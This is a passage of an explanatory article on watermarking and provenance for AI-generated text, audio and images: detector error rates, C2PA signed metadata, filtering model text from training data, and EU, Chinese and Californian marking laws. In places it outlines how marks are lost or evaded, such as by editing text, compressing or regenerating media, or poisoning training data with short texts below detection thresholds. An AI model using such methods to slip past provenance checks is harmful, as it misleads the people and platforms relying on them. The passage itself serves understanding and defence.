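Brookings argues that even a false-alarm rate of 1% is probably too high for many uses, including education. If a university checked 10,000 essays of about 400 tokens each, including 500 written by a watermarked model, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 95 of the 9,500 essays by students. At OpenAI's detection rate for unedited text, it would also flag 460 of the 500 generated essays. But if the cheating students had replaced a quarter of the words in each generated essay, it would flag only 85 of them, and more than half of all its flags would be wrong.

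OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of such errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

A missing watermark doesn't prove who wrote a text. An editor may have removed the mark, or the passage may have been too short or too factual to hold one. The writer may have used another company's model, which needs a different key, or a downloaded model with no watermark. OpenAI also leaves some of its models' text unmarked. When it introduced textGrain in October 2026, it planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the European Union, and developers had to turn the feature on themselves.

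Watermarks are less useful for preventing fraud when messages are short. A two-line request to pay an invoice has far fewer than 200 tokens, so a watermark would rarely be detectable in it. A fake relative's plea for money might also be too short.

A watermark also doesn't show that a text is deceptive, or even that AI supplied the ideas. If a woman writes a letter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry a watermark because Claude chose every word. If she has Claude correct only the punctuation, it may change too little for a watermark to be detected. Anthropic says its watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

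### Watermarks in sound and pictures

To watermark audio or images, a program adds a faint pattern to the sound wave or pixels, and a matching detector looks for it. Developers often train both programs on compressed, cropped and noisy copies so that the detector learns to find the pattern in damaged files.

Compression can still damage a watermark, because it discards details that people hardly notice, and a hidden pattern has to consist of such details. A phone call can do further damage by narrowing the range of frequencies. Someone who wants to remove a mark can also alter the file heavily or have another model recreate it, usually with some loss of quality. A stronger pattern survives more of this, but people may start to hear or see it.

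Even a watermark that survives a phone call helps only if someone or something checks for it during the call. The mother in Martinez could hardly have run a detector then. A phone company could check calls automatically, but it would need access to each voice service's detector, and it would miss clones from models that don't add watermarks.

### Signed records of where a file came from

Provenance metadata can hold more information than a watermark. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports it writes a record of how it made or edited a file, calculates a hash of the contents, and signs both with a private key. Another program can verify the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed.

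Camera makers and photo-editing programs also use the standard, so a record can describe a real photograph as well as a generated image. Anthropic attaches a record to supported files that Claude makes or processes, such as JPEGs. A valid signature shows which company or device signed the record, but it doesn't show that the scene is genuine, because someone could photograph a fake picture with a camera that signs its files.

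The record is easy to lose, even by accident. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a social network may drop it when compressing an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial. The test used only one video, but it shows that marking a file does little for viewers if the platform doesn't pass the information on.

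Watermarks and metadata can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI notes that watermarks generally carry less context than metadata and recommends using both where possible. In May 2026, it began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA records, and it lets anyone check images and audio on a website.

### Keeping generated text out of training data

Developers could also use watermarks to remove model-written text from their training data, which would reduce the risk of model collapse. A text watermark suits this better than metadata because it is in the words, so it remains when a developer extracts the text from a web page.

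The developer would need a detector for every major model, and false alarms would add up. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, notes that anyone looking for watermarks currently has to check each system in turn. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked documents, and their errors are independent, the share of unmarked documents that the filter removes is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share would be 2%. Developers might accept either figure, but a filter would also remove good machine translations, which could be a serious loss in languages with little text online.

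Access to detectors is another obstacle, because a company that keeps its watermark key secret decides who can test for the watermark. Sander and colleagues describe a two-key scheme in which a company publishes one key for a weaker public test and keeps the other for a full check.

These filters would do little against deliberate poisoning, because an attacker can choose a model that doesn't add a mark. An attacker who used a marked model might still escape notice by planting short texts. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested had only about 50 tokens each. If 65% of the tokens were green, as in the earlier example, a single comment would have a *z* of about 2.1, too low to flag at a 1% false-alarm rate.

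A developer who tested 100 such comments together would have 5,000 tokens and a *z* of about 21. Pooling texts could therefore expose a careless attacker, but the developer would first have to suspect that the comments belonged together.

### Marking laws in the EU, China and California

Until recently, a company that added a text watermark risked losing customers to one that didn't. In a 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to documents quoted by Willison (2024). A law that applies to every company removes much of this disadvantage.

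Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came on the market on or after that date, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It took effect for older systems on 2 December, along with the ban on intimate deepfakes, as iMagazine reported in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

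Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes and generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The rules for text make allowance for human review and editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, its measures include signed metadata and a hidden watermark that is hard to remove, supplemented by fingerprinting and logging. A fingerprint is a code that a company calculates from a finished output and stores, so that it can recognise copies later without having added anything to the file.

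The EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. IPTC says no existing technique meets all four criteria, so signatories commit to working towards them. For text, the threshold is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts.

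By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, and 103 had signed the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Of the six voice-cloning companies in the Consumer Reports test, only Resemble AI appears on the European Commission's list of signatories. The other five must still obey the law if they serve the European market, but they may comply in other ways.

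China and California have marking laws of their own.

| Place | In force | What AI services must do | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Mark audio, images, video and text | No separate duty for platforms under Article 50 |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Add visible or audible labels, and hidden labels in file metadata | Check the metadata and warn users about generated content |
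| California | 2 August 2026 | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly remove it |

China's rules address lost marks most directly. If a platform finds no label on a file but detects other signs that AI made it, the platform must tell users that the file may be AI-generated.

California's law doesn't cover text, and it applies only to generators with more than a million monthly users, so a small cloning service can be exempt. But starting in 2027, the law will also bar sites that host downloadable generators from knowingly offering one that doesn't add the required marks.

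The EU's duty also covers open-source systems, but someone running one at home can switch off a watermark that the software adds as a separate step. PLMJ notes that the code recommends building the watermark into the model. This would make it harder to remove, though fine-tuning might still weaken it.
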